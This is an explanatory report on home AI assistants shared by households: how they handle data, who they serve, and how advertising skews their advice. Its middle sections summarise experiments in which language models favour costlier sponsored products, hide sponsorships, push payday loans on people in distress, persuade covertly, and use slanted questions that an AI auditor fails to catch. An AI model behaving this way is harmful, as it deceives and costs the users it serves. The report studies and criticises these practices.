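# Whose interests do home AI assistants serve? Households with several vendors' assistants

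## How assistants work in a shared home, and what alignment means there

A home AI assistant is a conversational system that answers requests and carries out tasks through a home's speakers, screens, phones and appliances. Examples include Amazon's Alexa, Google's Gemini for Home and Apple's Siri. People ask them to play music, set timers, control lights and heating, and keep shopping lists. Newer versions also order goods and book services.

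An assistant's vendor is the company that runs it, and can change its behaviour remotely after the sale. Each device is tied to an account, whose holder controls its settings and request history. Most homes also contain other people. Residents are those who live there, with or without an account. Bystanders, such as visitors or a cleaner, neither own nor control the device, but it may record or affect them. Unlike a phone assistant, which usually has a single user, a kitchen speaker answers whoever is in the room.

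### From wake word to action

Suppose someone in that kitchen says, "Alexa, book us a table for Friday night." The steps below follow Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*; other vendors' systems differ in the details.

1. The device monitors the room for its wake word, the phrase that starts a recording, by comparing sounds with an acoustic pattern. At this point it stores no audio and sends none out of the house.

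2. When a sound matches, a light turns blue and the device starts sending a recording to Amazon's servers, beginning a fraction of a second before the wake word. Amazon now holds the audio.

3. The servers, which have more computing power than the speaker, check for the wake word again. If they do not find it, Amazon stops processing the audio and ends the stream. The check is there to catch false activations, which are recordings that some other speech or noise has set off.

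4. Amazon turns the recording into a text transcript and interprets it, sometimes with the help of other material in the account: past orders, calendars, notes, linked email.

5. If the task needs another company, Amazon passes on the content of the request, possibly as a transcript but not as a recording. A booking service gets the customer's name and email address only if the account holder has allowed it. When the speaker names no particular service, Amazon may send the request to several and choose between them. Had the request been about the heating, the thermostat's manufacturer might have kept a record of its own.

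6. The recording and the transcript go into the account's history, where the account holder can play, read and delete them, or have them expire after 3 or 18 months.

Deleting a recording does not affect any data the booking service holds, and Amazon may still keep records of the actions Alexa took and the products someone searched for. If an account holder chooses not to save recordings, Amazon still keeps transcripts for 30 days after the last exchange in a conversation. According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, human reviewers also look at an "extremely small sample" of interactions to help train its models.

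The vendor can also change this route. Reid (2025) explained in *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will now be sent* that Amazon disabled two privacy features on 28 March 2025. From that date Alexa devices sent every recording to the cloud, and customers who chose not to save their recordings lost personalised features. Some Echo speakers can still switch lights and plugs while offline, but they upload the recording once the connection returns.

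If a guest asked for the table, the recording is still saved in the account holder's history. Anyone in the room can press the button that cuts power to the microphones, but most of the other controls are managed through the account.

### What language models changed

Older assistants matched each spoken command to a prepared action. Assistants built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can handle open-ended speech. Amazon (2026) reports that Alexa+, the new version of Alexa, runs on its own models and those of the AI company Anthropic, and that customers interact with it more than twice as much as they did with the old version.

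The conversations are longer, and it is less clear when they begin and end. Amazon says some last for days because Alexa+ retains the context. Joining Alexa+ also turns on Follow Up Mode, which keeps a compatible device listening after it answers so that nobody has to repeat the wake word. Amazon acknowledges that the device can then mistake a remark to someone else in the room for another request. Everyone within earshot can tell from a wake word that a recording is starting, but in Follow Up Mode they have to notice a light. Google's similar feature, Continued Conversation, keeps listening for a few seconds after each answer.

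An assistant's memory can also cause problems in a shared home, by mixing up people's tastes or revealing one person's plans to another. If someone tells Alexa+ that they like Thai food, it may use that in later restaurant suggestions. It also keeps notes on request, and Amazon warns that anyone using the account's devices may be able to access them. Alexa+ may also pass details from earlier conversations to outside services. Amazon gives the example of telling a music service about a customer's beach holiday because the customer had been discussing snorkelling gear. This is mostly a convenience for someone living alone, but in a family it could reveal a holiday planned as a surprise. Amazon offers recognition of individual voices, which could keep people's tastes separate, but only for those who have set it up and whom the system identifies correctly.

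Voice purchasing and unprompted suggestions both predate language models, but they now cover more tasks. Alexa allows voice purchases by default, though the account holder can require a spoken code or turn them off. Alexa+ can also order a takeaway, book a ride or schedule a home repair. It can act on a hint, for example by adjusting the temperature when somebody says they are cold (Amazon, 2026). A feature called Hunches makes suggestions based on the state of the home's devices, past interactions and signals such as location. In some cases it acts without asking, for instance by turning off the lights when it infers that everyone is out. Hunches is on by default, including some of the automatic actions.

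Most of this comes from the vendor's own pages, which are good evidence of the default settings but not of how well the features work. Even so, it is fairly clear that assistants' mistakes are becoming more serious. A scripted assistant that got something wrong usually played the wrong song, while one that shops, books and adjusts the heating can cause problems for people who took no part in the conversation.

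### What is on sale and what is rumour

Alexa+ is the most widely available of the new assistants. In the United States it costs $19.99 a month, or nothing extra for Amazon Prime members, and either option covers the whole household. Amazon fully released it in Canada in June 2026 and offers it as an Early Access trial in eleven other countries. The latest is Japan, where the rollout began on 29 October. Amazon plans to add more than ten countries in 2027.

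Gemini for Home is Google's replacement for Google Assistant. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* lists twenty countries with early access. The basic functions are free. Longer free-form conversation needs a subscription, and a more expensive plan adds spoken searches of the home's camera footage and an evening summary of that footage, called Home Brief. Once a household switches to Gemini, the change is permanent and applies to everyone in the home and every compatible device, including any the household buys later.

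Apple released Siri AI, its rebuilt assistant, on 14 September 2026 and began selling HomeView, a smart home display, on 13 November. Apple announced that Siri AI can find information in a user's messages, emails and photos. Siri AI did not reach every Apple home product at launch, according to MacRumors' *Which Apple Home Devices Get Siri AI, and When* (2026), so a home full of Apple devices may contain both generations of Siri. HomeView has a camera for video calls and facial recognition. Digital Trends reported that settings files in its software suggest a future use as a security camera. Apple has not announced that use, but it has promised camera search and video summaries for its Home app, as CE Pro's *Apple Intelligence Brings Smarter Cameras, Home App Updates to Apple Ecosystem* (2026) reported in June.

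OpenAI's speaker is still a rumour. Bloomberg's sources describe a movable device without a screen that may use cameras, sensors and personal data to act more proactively. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot*, reported a plan to unveil it in 2026 and sell it in 2027, though the dates could change. A later Bloomberg report, covered in TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026), said the device would be shaped like a doughnut and cost $300 or more.

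An assistant can also act for a household without a smart speaker. According to Amazon, Alexa+ works through a phone app and a website as well as through Amazon's devices, and it can draft and send messages for a customer who links an email account. When one resident uses an assistant this way on a phone, the others may not know about it.

### An example household

Helen and Imran live with their son Adam (15), their daughter Leila (7), and Helen's mother, Margaret. Dorota, a childminder, comes every weekday afternoon. The family and its three assistants are fictional.

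Helen has an account with a large retailer, whose assistant runs the kitchen speaker and earns money when people shop. Imran has an account with an advertising company, whose assistant runs the living-room display and the indoor camera. He also pays a monthly subscription for a third assistant, on the family tablet, whose vendor has no other income from the household. Six people regularly talk near these devices, but only Helen and Imran hold accounts.

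Real vendors mix their sources of income. Amazon, for example, uses Alexa to sell goods and show ads, and charges some customers a subscription. Separating these sources in an invented house makes it easier to see which incentive is at work.

### Whose assistant is it?

In AI research, alignment usually means that a system does what its developer or user intends. For a tool with one user, that roughly means doing what the user says. This rule doesn't work in Helen and Imran's house because "the user" may be any of several people. A person or organisation on whose behalf an assistant acts is called a principal. One request can involve a vendor, an account holder, a speaker and a person affected by the result, and these may be four different parties.

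Leila, who is seven, asks the kitchen speaker to order a toy. The purchase is charged to Helen's card, and the retailer gains from the sale. An assistant that obeys whoever is talking would spend Helen's money without asking her.

That suggests the assistant should obey the account holder instead, which works for the toy. But one evening Imran asks the living-room display what happened in the house that day, and it describes Dorota's afternoon. He is both the speaker and the account holder, and his instruction is clear, so any rule based on obedience would allow this answer, even though Dorota is the one it affects. Google lets household managers decide whether guests and children may search the camera history. A manager could give Dorota that access, but the setting wouldn't let her decide whether Imran searches for footage of her.

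Margaret asks the kitchen speaker which washing powder to buy. Nobody else's privacy or money is at stake and no instruction conflicts with hers, but the retailer may earn more from one answer than from another. This is a conflict of interest, because the best answer for Margaret may not be the best one for the vendor. Obeying her request doesn't protect her, since the speaker could recommend any powder and still be doing what she asked.

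An assistant in a shared home is better defined as aligned when it acts in the interests of the people it affects, within limits those people could accept. This definition includes Dorota, whose interests would otherwise be ignored, but it does not give her an equal vote on the thermostat. It also covers interests that an instruction leaves out, such as Margaret's interest in a recommendation that nobody has biased.

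The second half of the definition guards against an assistant or vendor that is too sure about what is good for people. Some Echo speakers can start an automated routine when they detect coughing. A routine that alerted Helen whenever her mother coughed at night might well serve Margaret's health, but Margaret might still refuse to have it in her bedroom. In most circumstances her refusal should settle the matter, even if Helen is right about the cough.

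The wording is "could accept" rather than "have accepted" because actual consent is often missing. Nobody asked Dorota, and Leila is too young for her agreement to mean much. A workable test is whether a person would accept a practice if she knew what the device records and who can hear the recordings, and could say no without losing her job or her home. Someone has to answer on a young child's behalf, considering the child's interests rather than their own.

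There is a serious case for the simpler rule of obeying the account holder. It is predictable, gives the household one person to complain to, and keeps software from passing judgement on family life. Few people want an assistant that questions routine requests, but the broader definition rarely requires that. With timers, music and most lighting, everyone else in the house would also accept the assistant doing what the person speaking asks. The two rules differ only over a smaller set of requests, mostly ones that involve money, other people's information or control over someone else's room.

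The definition has its own weaknesses. It does not rank conflicting interests. If Helen wants to read Adam's questions to the tablet and Adam wants them private, both have a real interest, and the definition alone can rule out only arrangements that one of them could never reasonably accept. A vendor can also always say that people would have agreed to what its device does. Telling the people concerned what the device does and seeing what they refuse can at least partly test that claim.

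## When the vendor profits from a worse answer

Suppose Margaret asks the kitchen speaker about washing powder, and it recommends one that costs twice as much as an equally good rival. The reason may be that the assistant misheard her or used an old price, rather than anything to do with the retailer's interests.

### Conflicts, mistakes and open selling

Ordinary mistakes sometimes cost Margaret money and sometimes lose the retailer a sale. When a conflict of interest influences an assistant, its answers tend to favor the vendor. A single recommendation can't show which has happened. A better test is to change which powder earns the retailer most, keep everything else the same, and see whether the recommendation changes too. Researchers can do this by choosing the sponsors at random.

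Open selling is different because the customer can allow for the seller's interest. A supermarket demonstrator who hands Margaret a free sample wants her to buy, but she knows who employs him and can discount his praise. With a sponsored recommendation, a third party has paid for a suggestion to be made or favoured. This can be just as harmless if Margaret knows about the payment and can look at the alternatives herself. Those conditions give her some protection from the conflict of interest, but they don't remove it.

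A vendor's interests can also conflict with the user's on one question but not the next. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) defines an online shop's aim as misaligned with the user's for a given decision when pursuing it can favour something other than the user's best option. The same ranking rule may therefore serve Margaret badly on batteries but well on washing powder, if the retailer's most profitable powder is also the best one for her.

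### How a home assistant earns money

Vendors have four main ways to earn from an assistant in the home, and each puts different answers at risk.

| Source of income | The vendor earns more when | Answers most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | people keep paying and their requests cost little to process | whether a cheaper plan would do; difficult questions that need a lot of computing |
| Retail margin | people buy more, or buy the most profitable products | which product to choose; whether to buy at all; whether another shop is cheaper |
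| Advertising | people notice paid suggestions and act on them | recommendations of products, films, restaurants and tradespeople |
| Lock-in | leaving becomes awkward | which new device to buy; whether a rival's product would work; when to reorder |

Subscriptions seem to create the least conflict of interest. The vendor of Imran's tablet assistant gains nothing by recommending a particular powder. But it still has a reason to economise, because better answers need a more capable model or more computing, and the vendor pays for both.

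The retail margin is the oldest of these incentives. *When the Umpire is also a Player*, a 2021 paper on Amazon's marketplace, compared sponsored recommendations with ordinary ones. The sponsored ones were significantly biased towards Amazon's own brands. Amazon runs the auction for advertising space and also competes in it against other sellers. That evidence comes from web pages and is several years old, but the incentive is the same when the recommendation comes from a speaker.

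Amazon's advertising business brought in $19.64 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 11% on a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11%*). That was just under a tenth of the company's total net sales of $201.9 billion (Amazon, 2026). These figures cover the whole company, and Alexa's share of them may be small.

Lock-in is less visible because it works through convenience. Amazon's shopping assistant can automate routine purchases, so a powder that Margaret accepts once could keep arriving without anyone reconsidering it. If sponsorship influenced the first choice, it also influences every repeat order. A vendor with several sources of income can earn a fee from the advertiser, a margin on the sale and further income from repeat orders, all from a single recommendation.

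### Advertising in Alexa+

On 31 July 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that advertising could help people discover products during longer conversations and act "as a lever to drive revenue", according to SAN's *Amazon’s CEO says ads could soon be coming to Alexa+ conversations*. Digital Watch's *Amazon plans to bring ads to Alexa+ chats* described the approach as not yet fully developed.

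About two weeks later, Amazon Ads' *Alexa+ tests product discovery through conversational AI* (2025) announced that sponsored products would appear in shopping conversations in the United States on the Echo Show, Amazon's smart speaker with a screen. Someone who asks for a recommendation may now get both paid and unpaid suggestions. Advertisers needn't do anything extra, because Amazon draws on the campaigns they already run in its shop.

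In April 2026 Amazon also extended its Sponsored Tiles, which promote films and television channels, to Alexa+ requests. Amazon Ads' *Prime Video Sponsored Tiles ads now available on Alexa+* (2026) explains that customers can subscribe, rent or buy by voice or touch. By June Amazon offered what it calls Conversational Ads as well, which bring a brand's message into a conversation when it seems relevant. Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) lists audio and still-image versions, and automatic enrolment for existing advertisers.

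Amazon Ads' *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026) introduced the newest and most far-reaching format, Agentic Ads, on 23 June, with the pizza chain Papa Johns and three musicians among the first advertisers. In Amazon's example, someone looking for dinner ideas on a Friday night sees a pizza advertisement on an Echo Show and starts an order. Alexa uses their favourite toppings from past conversations to suggest a large pepperoni, then places the order. In a shared kitchen, those toppings could be anybody's favourites.

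On a website, a shopper usually goes from an advertisement to a shop to buy, and can compare offers on the way. With an Agentic Ad, Alexa+ shows the offer, answers questions about it and takes the payment. Amazon Ads presents this shorter route as a benefit to both sides, and it probably is for somebody ordering a pizza, but it also means that the same assistant gives the advice and makes the sale.

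None of this shows that advertising makes Alexa+ give worse advice. Amazon's announcements include no test of whether customers end up with worse products. Researchers have instead recreated the situation themselves.

### The flight-booking experiments

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, began with the question of what a helpful speaker owes a listener. They took their standards from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in a cooperative conversation tell the truth, give as much information as the listener needs, stay relevant and speak clearly. Combining these with American advertising rules, they identified seven situations in which a language model has to choose between the user and the company:

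1. Two products are equally good, but the sponsored one is dearer. Which does the model recommend?
2. The user asks for a particular product. Does the model buy it, or interrupt with a sponsored alternative?
3. The model describes both products. Does it do so fairly, or use lies and flattery?
4. It recommends a sponsored product. Does it mention the sponsorship?
5. The sponsored product has a flaw. Does it mention the flaw?
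6. It can do a task by itself. Does it do so, or send the user to a sponsored service?
7. A sponsored service would probably harm the user. Does it recommend the service anyway?

For the first, Wu and colleagues had each model play the assistant on a flight-booking site. In the system prompt, which holds standing instructions that the customer doesn't see, they named the sponsoring airlines and asked the model to favour them. They deliberately made this a mild suggestion and left the decision to the model. A customer then asked for a flight on a fixed route and date. The model had two to choose from, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. The researchers picked the sponsors at random in each trial, so an airline's reputation couldn't explain the results.

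The researchers tested 23 models from seven families, with 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and customer wealth. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Rewording the sponsorship instruction in two ways made no significant difference.

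The models also treated customers differently according to how rich they seemed from details such as their occupation. On average, they recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of customers who seemed rich and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. The gap was around 60 points for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and only 2 points for Claude 4.5 Opus. A rich traveller gets nothing for the extra $700, though one could defend the difference in treatment because the loss hurts them less. Helen's retailer can judge her wealth from years of orders, whereas a booking site has to guess at a stranger's.

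A follow-up experiment gave the models exact figures for wealth and commission. Wu and colleagues then fitted this equation to the recommendations:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper price − dearer price) ÷ wealth + γ × commission rate × dearer price

Here α is the model's basic tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, β is the weight it gives to the customer's money, and γ is the weight it gives to the company's commission. The middle term is negative because it subtracts the sponsored price from the cheaper one, and it moves towards zero as the customer gets richer. Most models had a high α and gave some weight to the customer's money. The commission had a less consistent effect, although models that already recommended the sponsored flight nearly every time could hardly recommend it more often.

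So the models mostly followed a request to favour certain airlines, though somewhat less when the customer seemed unable to afford the fare. They weren't working out how to make the most money. That is not very reassuring, because one sentence in the system prompt was enough to get this result, and a vendor wouldn't have to build an assistant that maximises profit.

Results in the other situations were mixed. When customers asked to book a particular airline, every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative, and GPT-5.1 did so in 88% of trials. The researchers detected no false statements about the flights. But when the models raised an alternative, they left out its price in 21% of replies on average and its sponsorship in 65%.

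No model behaved well in every test. GPT-5.1 never advertised a study service to someone with a maths problem, but it recommended payday lenders, which make expensive short-term loans, in 71% of trials to someone in financial trouble. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended the lenders, but when it mentioned a sponsored flight, it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time. A vendor's good record on one kind of conflict is therefore weak evidence of how its assistant will handle another.

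Telling the models to act only for the customer helped in many cases, but the two newest GPT models still often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. The study is a limited guide to home assistants because it used text, measured the customer's interest mainly by price, and introduced sponsorship only through a prompt. A vendor could instead train a model to behave much better or much worse.

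### Newer models and biased shops

Some evidence suggests that models released since then are harder to steer, though it comes from a slightly different conflict, in which the shop has a sponsor but the assistant doesn't. For *CAVEAT*, Li and colleagues built nine imitation marketplaces and gave AI agents shopping tasks, each with exactly one best product. Every task had two versions with the same goods and prices, one presented neutrally and the other using eight common sales tactics, such as sponsored placement, costs that appear late and claims that stock is running out.

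Across five model families, the agents bought the best product in 78.6% of attempts in the neutral shops and 17.3% in the others. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most robust, though on a low reasoning setting it still fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. More reasoning raised its success rate to 90% in the ordinary general shop despite the tactics, but didn't help when the catalogue grew to 2,112 products. With that catalogue, it succeeded in 90% of attempts in the neutral shop but in none of 50 attempts in the shop with the tactics, each time choosing a product from the first of 88 pages of results. A procedure that made it commit to the user's criteria before browsing and check its decision before buying raised the latter success rate to 80%.

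This matters even for Imran's subscription assistant. If he asks it to order from the retailer's site, the retailer can still influence the result, so even an assistant with no conflict of interest needs to be able to deal with other parties' conflicts.

### A prompt that works, if someone says it

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two OpenAI models. The basic finding held up, with the open-weight models recommending the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials and the OpenAI models in 53.0%.

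They then added a sentence of at most thirty tokens (the word fragments that models process) to the customer's message, asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell to 1.0% for the open-weight models and to zero for OpenAI's. For GPT-4o, this worked better than changing the operator's instructions to favour the customer, which only cut the rate from 45% to 26%.

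The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because another language model marked the replies. For the same thousand replies, the sponsored rate was 47%, 65% or 71% depending on which model did the marking. The effect of the comparison prompt held with all three markers, with sponsored rates between 1% and 2%.

The two OpenAI models also promoted a harmful product, recommending a payday lender to a customer in financial distress in all 200 trials. The open-weight models did so in 958 out of 1,000. Maier and colleagues argue that informing users better would not solve this, because such a customer is unlikely to shop around. That is plausible, but they tested their prompts only on the flights, not on the loan recommendations.

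Margaret is unlikely to ask a kitchen speaker for a neutral comparison table, and she wouldn't enjoy listening to one. The instruction also specified the cheapest acceptable flight, which gave the model a rule for deciding. That rule suits two similar flights better than washing powder, where she may care about her skin as well as the price. And the model in the experiment was given both flights, whereas a retailer's assistant also chooses which products go into the table.

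A plainer request might prevent most sponsored recommendations. Another of the prompts told the assistant to pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule and not to discuss sponsorship. It cut the sponsored rate to 2.4% for the open-weight models and 6.5% for OpenAI's. People do ask a speaker questions like "What's the cheapest powder for sensitive skin?" But Margaret has to know what she wants to ask that, and people often ask for a recommendation because they don't know.

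A spoken answer also gives people fewer options to compare. *Alexa, in you, I trust!* (Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2022) compared an Echo speaker's responses to 1,000 shopping requests with the same searches run at the same moment on Amazon's desktop site. Alexa typically described a single product and added it to the shopping cart. For about 68% of the requests, the desktop site ranked at least one other product as more relevant than Alexa's choice. For 30 of the requests on which the two differed, the study also showed people both products, and they preferred the desktop site's first choice about 73% of the time.

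The study used one account in India and a version of Alexa that predates language models. It also doesn't show that Alexa's choices earned Amazon more money, so by the test set out earlier, they may have been errors. But it does show how much depends on the first suggestion when only one is spoken. An assistant can help by offering two or three options without being asked. A screen helps too, but Margaret may be at the sink with her back to it.

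### Persuasion and leading questions

The flight studies measured what models recommend. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether people follow such recommendations. In the study, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles, believing they would receive it. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored and promoted them in different ways. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while others talked to one of five leading language models.

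| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, placed near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, placed first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

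Random choice would have produced about 20%. Moving from a search page to a chatbot made no significant difference when the chatbot described the books neutrally, but telling the model to sell made a big difference. Warnings and labels made participants better at spotting the promotion, but the fall from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant.

The models praised the sponsored books warmly, but the techniques most closely associated with a sponsored choice made the other books look worse, either by adding doubts and caveats or by describing them flatly. The researchers didn't vary these techniques separately, so this is only a correlation, but it suggests that a check for exaggerated praise would miss much of the problem. A speaker that names only one powder can favor it without making the others look worse.

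Salvi and colleagues offered everyone a dollar in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. After the researchers explained the experiment, the share fell by about 5 points in the groups that had met a persuasive chatbot, so most people who had wanted their book still wanted it. This is real but weak evidence, in the advertisers' favour, that the buyers were no worse off. The books were well-liked novels, so even a random pick was unlikely to be terrible, and nobody was spending their own money. A bad loan or an unsuitable boiler would be a harder test. The experiment also covered a single session, whereas a family talks to its speaker every day and may come to trust it more or less.

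The 61.2% isn't a fair estimate for Alexa+, because Amazon's public descriptions don't show it instructing the assistant to talk customers out of unsponsored products. Amazon's Conversational Ads seem to fall somewhere between neutral placement and active persuasion, and these results show that their effect on customers' choices would depend heavily on where in that range they fall.

An assistant can also influence a choice through the questions it asks before recommending anything. Suppose one pair of headphones is more comfortable, a rival has better sound, and their batteries are equally good. If the comfortable pair is sponsored, the assistant can ask, "Which matters more to you, comfort or battery life?" Because the question leaves out sound, someone who cares most about sound can answer honestly and still end up with the wrong pair.

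In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Li (2026) tested this with simulated shoppers. One model asked a question, the shopper answered truthfully, and a second model that knew nothing about the sponsorship made the recommendation. When Li mentioned the platform's interest to the questioner but told it to remain helpful, no choices changed. When Li told it to leave out the rival's main advantage, the share of sponsored choices rose from 40% to 70%.

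This was a small test, with 40 cases built from one template and preferences that the researcher had invented. The assistant did harm only when explicitly instructed to mislead, so the test doesn't show that any real assistant does this. It does show how an auditor could miss bias. An AI judge reviewed 20 of the one-sided conversations and found every recommendation consistent with what the shopper had said, including five that left the shopper clearly worse off. An auditor checking the kitchen speaker would therefore need to examine its questions as well as its answers.

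### The case for advertising

There is a decent argument that the household is better off with the advertisements. Good answers cost money to produce, and advertising can cover that cost for people who can't or won't spend $20 a month. Advertisements sometimes tell people about things they'd want but wouldn't have thought to ask for. If the assistant clearly labels what is sponsored, adults can make up their own minds.

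Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, examined the first of these claims with an economic model. A single company offers a menu of plans, each with its own quality of service, amount of advertising and price. A customer's benefit from a plan is

U = θ × q × (1 − δa) − T

where θ is how much the customer values quality, q is the quality supplied, a is the amount of advertising on a scale from 0 to 1, δ is how badly advertising spoils the service, and T is the price. The company earns from prices and advertising, and better service makes its advertising more valuable.

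Without advertising, the vendor in this model offers no useful service to the customers who value quality least. Serving them would cost money, and a good cheap plan would tempt better-paying customers to switch down. Advertising can make it profitable to improve the cheap plan, because a better plan also brings in advertising revenue. Some of these customers then get a useful service, which supports the claim about access.

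In the same model, advertising leaves some customers worse off, including people who never see an advertisement. Customers on the middle plans get a worse service than they would without advertising. Those on the ad-free plan get the same service but pay more for it, because their alternatives have become less attractive. In one worked example, customers as a group did best when the company could use up to 78% of the maximum amount of advertising. A complete ban came second and unlimited advertising last. In other versions of the model, though, slightly tightening the limit hurts customers, because some at the bottom lose their service. The result supports moderate limits in some markets, but the numbers are illustrative, and a regulator can't use them to decide where to set a limit.

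The model assumes a monopoly, and competition between vendors could change its results. It also assumes that whoever chooses the plan is the one who uses it. Helen chooses the plan for her kitchen, but everyone there hears the advertisements. If she accepts them to save money, Margaret may bear much of the burden.

Free access is a weaker defence of advertising in Alexa+ than in a free chatbot, because Amazon already charges for Alexa+, directly or as part of Prime. The advertising may keep the price down, but customers can't tell by how much.

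In Li's simulated test, the sponsored product was the best one in 16 of the 40 cases, so an assistant that refused to mention anything sponsored would sometimes give bad advice. Amazon Ads reports that nearly 20% of shoppers who interact with one of its AI-powered shopping prompts continue the conversation about that brand, and that adding these prompts to one type of advertisement raises conversions, the share of people who go on to buy, by 6%. Those figures show that the advertisements work for advertisers, but to show that they help shoppers, Amazon would need to compare what people bought with what they would have chosen from a neutral list.

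Disclosure is the least reliable of the three. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave 179 people a chatbot and included advertisements in its replies to some of them. About half of those shown a disclosure still noticed no advertising. People rated replies with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than replies without advertisements, but trusted the chatbot less when it disclosed the advertisements. A vendor that labels its advertisements may therefore lose trust to one that doesn't, which is a reason not to let each vendor decide whether to label them.

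Labels do have some effect. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a collection of more than 18,000 human judgements, they changed where in a reply people preferred an advertisement to appear. They may matter more when AI agents do the shopping. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah et al., 2025) found that agents were less likely to pick a product marked "Sponsored" but much more likely to pick one that the shop had marked "Overall Pick". A shop could therefore use the "Overall Pick" label to influence agents that avoid sponsored products.

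The case is strongest if vendors keep advertisements apart from advice. OpenAI says that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and Ji and colleagues note that it reported annualised advertising revenue of $1 billion in August 2026. So a vendor can at least promise separation and still build a large business. The e-book experiment gives some support for separation, since neutral placement influenced few people while active selling influenced many. Whether the law should require separation or a broader duty of loyalty is a question about remedies.

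Advertisements are also harder to separate from answers by voice. On a display, a vendor can put the advertisement in a box beside the answer, where Margaret can ignore it. A speaker without a screen has to read one after the other. Using a different voice for the advertisement, or playing a sound before it, might work better than saying "sponsored" in the middle of a sentence, but someone who walks into the kitchen halfway through would still miss the warning.

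## Several vendors in one home

If the kitchen speaker keeps recommending an expensive washing powder, Margaret can ask another vendor's display in the living room instead. The usual argument for competition is that a vendor that gives biased advice risks losing the household to a rival, and here the rival is already in the house. But Margaret has to notice the bias first, and moving a whole household to another vendor is harder than asking a different device. How much harder depends partly on how the vendors share the home.

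### Who answers, and what each vendor learns

Helen and Imran have separate devices from different vendors. They could also buy one speaker that runs two assistants, or use a single assistant that calls on other companies' services.

| Arrangement | Who decides which assistant or service answers | What each vendor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Separate devices in one room | The person talking, by using a wake word | What people say to its own assistant, what false activations record, and the state of any appliance it controls jointly with a rival |
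| Two assistants on one device | The person talking; for a button press, the manufacturer or the customer | What people say to its own assistant, and a little about activities the other assistant started |
| One assistant calling outside services | The assistant's vendor, unless the person names a service | The assistant's vendor gets the whole conversation; the outside service gets whatever the assistant passes on |

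Separate devices need no agreement between vendors, so nothing coordinates them by default. If Follow Up Mode has kept the kitchen speaker listening, the speaker may record a question that Margaret is asking another device. A speaker manufacturer can sometimes coordinate the assistants. Sonos lets customers group a speaker running Alexa with one running Google Assistant, and applies a command given to either assistant to the whole group.

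When an assistant uses outside services, the person talking chooses the assistant but often not the company that handles the request. Margaret may know which assistant she asked but not who supplied the answer.

### The Voice Interoperability Initiative

Amazon launched the Voice Interoperability Initiative in 2019 to put several assistants on the same device, each with its own wake word. More than 30 companies joined at the start, including Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent. Amazon also invited Google, Apple and Samsung, but none was a founding member, according to Voicebot's *Amazon, Baidu, Cerence, Microsoft, Tencent, and 30 Other Companies Launch Voice Interoperability Initiative* (2019). A year later the initiative had 77 members, as Rubenson (2020) reported in *Voice Interoperability Initiative Welcomes Facebook, Garmin and Xiaomi*.

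Amazon stood to gain from this. Facebook, Orange and Deutsche Telekom already sold devices that ran two assistants at once, one of them Alexa. Voicebot argued that a broad alliance would make it harder for Google or Apple to insist that a device run only their own assistant.

Amazon wrote the initiative's design guidance, with feedback from members. Suppose Helen and Imran buy a speaker that runs both of their assistants. Under *Customer Choice and Agent Invocation*, both wake words should work at all times, with one main exception. Once Imran has woken an assistant and it is sending his words to the cloud, the device should ignore the other wake word, so that he can ask one assistant about the other without waking both. One assistant also shouldn't be able to wake the other by saying its name. But while an assistant is talking, anyone can interrupt it by calling the other one.

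Other rules limit what the vendors learn. The manufacturer should send a recording only to the assistant the customer meant to call. If Helen sets a timer with one assistant and Imran stops it with the other, the second assistant should learn only that a timer is sounding and that it can stop the timer. Amazon's *Baseline Guidance Summary* excludes from this information the timer's length and the name of the assistant that set it, and bars the second assistant from using it for anything else.

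An assistant that can't help may also summon one that can. VentureBeat explained that no data passes between the two assistants, so the customer has to repeat the request. Repeating it is a nuisance, but the lack of data transfer prevents the first vendor from sharing a conversation the customer thought was with one company.

These rules are sensible but voluntary. They cover assistants that share a device, so they don't apply to a kitchen speaker and a living-room display from different companies.

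### Sonos and Google

Sonos wanted its speakers to run Alexa and Google Assistant at the same time, and had reportedly been working on this since 2017. Its customers could install either assistant, but had to turn one off to use the other. Sonos blamed Google for this restriction. According to a *Washington Post* report summarised by What Hi-Fi?, Google's agreement with hardware partners required that its assistant "operates as the only general-purpose AI" on the device. Amazon told the newspaper that it had no objection to sharing a device.

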